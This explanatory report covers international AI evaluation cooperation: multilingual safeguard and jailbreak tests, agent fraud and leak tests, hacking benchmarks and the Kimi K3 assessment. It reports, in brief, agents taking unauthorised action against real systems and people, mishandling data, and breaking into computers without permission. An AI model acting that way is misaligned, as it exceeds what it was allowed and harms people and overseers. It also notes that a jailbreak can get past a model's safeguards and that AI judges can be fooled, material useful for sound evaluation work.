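A country that cannot hire enough testers can share the work with others. In November 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already dropped "safety" from its name.

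The network had the same ten members in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Neither India nor China is a member. That month, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reports.

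The network's members compare methods, run tests together and publish advice, much as nuclear regulators did when several of them reviewed the same reactor. The network does not license or restrict models.

### What members share

At their July meeting in Seoul, the members presented their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. It explains how to choose a *benchmark* (a standard set of test tasks), make two evaluations comparable, and draw out a model's full ability.

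Canada's institute published a companion piece on what evaluators should disclose. It recommends being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withholding sensitive test material on weapons and hacking and details of successful *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), because attackers could use them. Developers might also train on published questions, deliberately or not, and their later models would then score well without being more capable or safer.

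Membership in the network does not give access to unreleased models. The European Commission is a member, but it could not test Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the British institute could. Members also cannot assume that the American institute, CAISI, will share what it learns from developers. In February, CAISI (2026) promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Other members presumably do the same for their own countries, but most frontier developers are based in the United States.

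### Safety tests in ten languages

In February 2025, all the members except the United States took part in a joint exercise to test whether model safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes their tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The members used 699 English prompts. Some were requests for private information or for help with a crime or a breach of copyright, and others were attempts to jailbreak the model. The members translated these into nine languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Speakers of each language judged the answers.

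On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but these averages hide much larger differences. When prompts tried to jailbreak the models in Japanese, Korean or Kiswahili, only about half the answers from at least one model were acceptable. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points on one type of harm. On privacy, however, one model did about 14 points worse in English than in its best language.

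The exercise also checked whether an AI model could mark the answers, which would make testing much cheaper. The AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on less than about 5% in four of the ten languages. In a typical disagreement, the answer began with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. An evaluator who did not speak Japanese and relied on the judge would probably have thought the models safer than they were.

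Local law can also change the right answer to a test prompt. Canada's institute handled the Cantonese tests and judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but helping was legal in Canada because the copyright had expired there in 2016.

A host country therefore has knowledge that a tester in San Francisco may lack, although people in other countries may have it too. Canada could test Cantonese because it has Cantonese speakers, and network members tested Telugu without India's involvement. It is probably harder to find someone abroad who knows a country's copyright law or common frauds.

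The exercise used a single run per language and few human markers, so its figures are only indicative. The published results also identify the models only as A and B, so a Kenyan bank could learn that the choice of model matters a great deal in Kiswahili, but not which one to choose.

### How small changes in method affect results

The same nine members later tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email and payment systems. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks tested whether the agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, and Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

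One agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. These rates reflect both safety and competence, because an agent failed if it helped to steal money, refused a harmless job or could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

English had the highest pass rate overall, at about 40%, but only one of the two agents did better in English. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a 40% pass rate by about eight points in either direction. Translation also caused failures. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the tool that the agent had to use, the tool could stop working, and the mismatch could make the agent appear less safe in that language.

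Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the part of the exercise on hacking. They gave two open-weight models the same puzzles and varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the models' tools made no significant difference. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success but not the other's. The testers had kept the unaffected model from choosing the least likely words, which may explain the difference.

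Chance variation between attempts affected the results more than most of the settings did. On the easier benchmark, one model solved 57% of the puzzles on some of its ten attempts but not on others, and the other model did the same on 49%. An evaluator who tried each puzzle once could easily have concluded that a model lacked an ability it had. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so an institute with little money could stop at about five without losing much precision.

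Given these results, a law that barred models above a certain hacking score would have to specify the benchmark, the number of attempts and the sampling temperature. Otherwise a developer could choose whichever settings kept its model below the limit.

### Testing a model without the developer's consent

A government needs the developer's help to test a closed model with its safeguards off. But it can download an open-weight model, remove the safeguards itself and test the model for as long as it likes without telling the developer. A foreign government also cannot switch off the downloaded copy, whereas Washington in effect switched off Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

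Testing an open-weight model does require enough hardware to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip can hold.

Kimi K3 put the United States in the position of a host country. American officials have no authority over Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, and had to judge its model from outside. CAISI had already tested the company's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, in this way. This time it worked with the British institute, and the two published their results on 23 July, a week after the launch.

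The joint assessment, published by CAISI (2026), used two main tests. One of them, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model most capable of hacking. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, which the leading models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

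The other test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had first completed in April. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The target network was also weakly defended. The weights were not yet public, and the agencies could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

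The agencies tested the American models with their safeguards off, but a criminal with an ordinary account would face those safeguards. The safeguards on Kimi K3, the Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting attacks. It may therefore be more useful to some criminals than the American models, even though it is less capable.

Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Any government with the hardware could then repeat the two agencies' tests and run the ones they had left out. A government would still need access to the company to see what Moonshot was training next.

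### How much warning open models give

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The seven-month estimate comes from simulated networks, on which GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

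The institute describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can get the same ability without safeguards. How much of that time a country has depends on where it gets its information. Suppose that a closed model with a new hacking ability comes out on 1 January, and an open one matches it four to seven months later:

| Source of information | When the country learns of the ability | Time left before an open model has it |
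|---|---|---|
| Its own test of the closed model before release | December | Slightly more than 4 to 7 months |
| Another institute's report, two weeks after release | Mid-January | About 3½ to 6½ months |
| Its own week-long test of the open model | Early May to early August | None |

A country that relies only on its own tests of open models gets no warning, because attackers can download each model on the same day as its testers. By then, criminals may have been misusing a comparable closed model for months. The country can get most of the available warning by reading what better-placed institutes publish, if they publish quickly.

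A country's own tests are still worth running because they can show how exposed its systems are. A health ministry could have an open model attack a copy of its hospitals' network and see what breaks, without showing the network to a foreign company. The tests can also be cheap. The institute estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either Claude model.

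The estimate of four to seven months is based on a few models, and the next gap could be shorter or longer. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview did, though less reliably, but it was far behind the leaders on ExploitBench. The institute cautions that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

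The estimate also covers only hacking. Open models could be much closer to the frontier in biology, or much further behind, depending on what their developers trained them on. A government worried about biological weapons would need to measure that gap separately.

### What smaller countries gain

Singapore has gained influence by doing much of the network's work. It led the language exercise and the tests for fraud and leaks, and used its own open-source software to run the models for every language. It also plans to certify private companies that test AI, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). The network's guidance for outside evaluators could help Singapore decide what to require of those companies.

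This arrangement suits Kenya because Singapore sent the models' answers to the other members for marking, so Kenya needed Kiswahili speakers more than computing power. Its testers could also choose frauds to add to an international test. France's institute has since published advice that evaluators with limited resources should first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then start with a lightweight test.

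Japan supplied one of the sets of prompts in the language exercise, which found that automated marking was least reliable in Japanese. South Korea checked whether temperature and model size affected agents' safety. It then worked with Singapore on twelve realistic office and customer service tasks. Singapore AISI reports that agents sometimes completed these tasks but mishandled data along the way. A company that checked only whether the task was completed would miss this. South Korea may benefit more than most members from this experience, because it has a binding law on evaluation and will have to judge whether developers' tests are any good.

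By staying outside the network, a country can miss the chance to shape tests in its own languages, as India did. In the tests of agents, the AI judges disagreed with human markers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya, as a member, could help interpret the Kiswahili results and suggest changes to the method, but testers from other countries handled the two Indian languages. India can still read the findings and run the same open-source tests itself.

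Membership of the network gives an institute no legal powers and no secure laboratory. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the well-resourced British institute disclosed nineteen cases across ten test runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A small institute that downloaded a powerful open model would face the same danger with fewer staff to contain it.

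### The September call for mandatory testing

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty countries and the European Commission supported it at its launch, and Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later. The signatories wanted mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

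The call directs its demand for mandatory testing at companies and does not specify who would enforce it. Five of the network's ten members signed at the launch: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission. The United States and China did not sign, so the call lacked the support of the governments with the most direct power over frontier developers. The signatories could still make testing a condition of sale in their own markets, and companies would find a requirement shared by twenty countries harder to ignore than one from Kenya alone.

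They also proposed that UN members explore a new international institution to set standards, help with verification and bring states together when models become dangerously capable. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that serious global coordination will become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. The call mentioned recent cases of AI systems getting into real computers without permission, but those incidents had evidently not been enough to get the United States or China to join.

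Some American developers have since accepted part of the idea. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a declaration with six governments in Paris on 9 November (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were not among the first signatories. The declaration supports a role for the network in making evaluations comparable and accessible to more countries. Its signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This would help countries that cannot run their own tests, but the details of a dangerous hacking ability would probably count as sensitive and not be shared by whoever found it.
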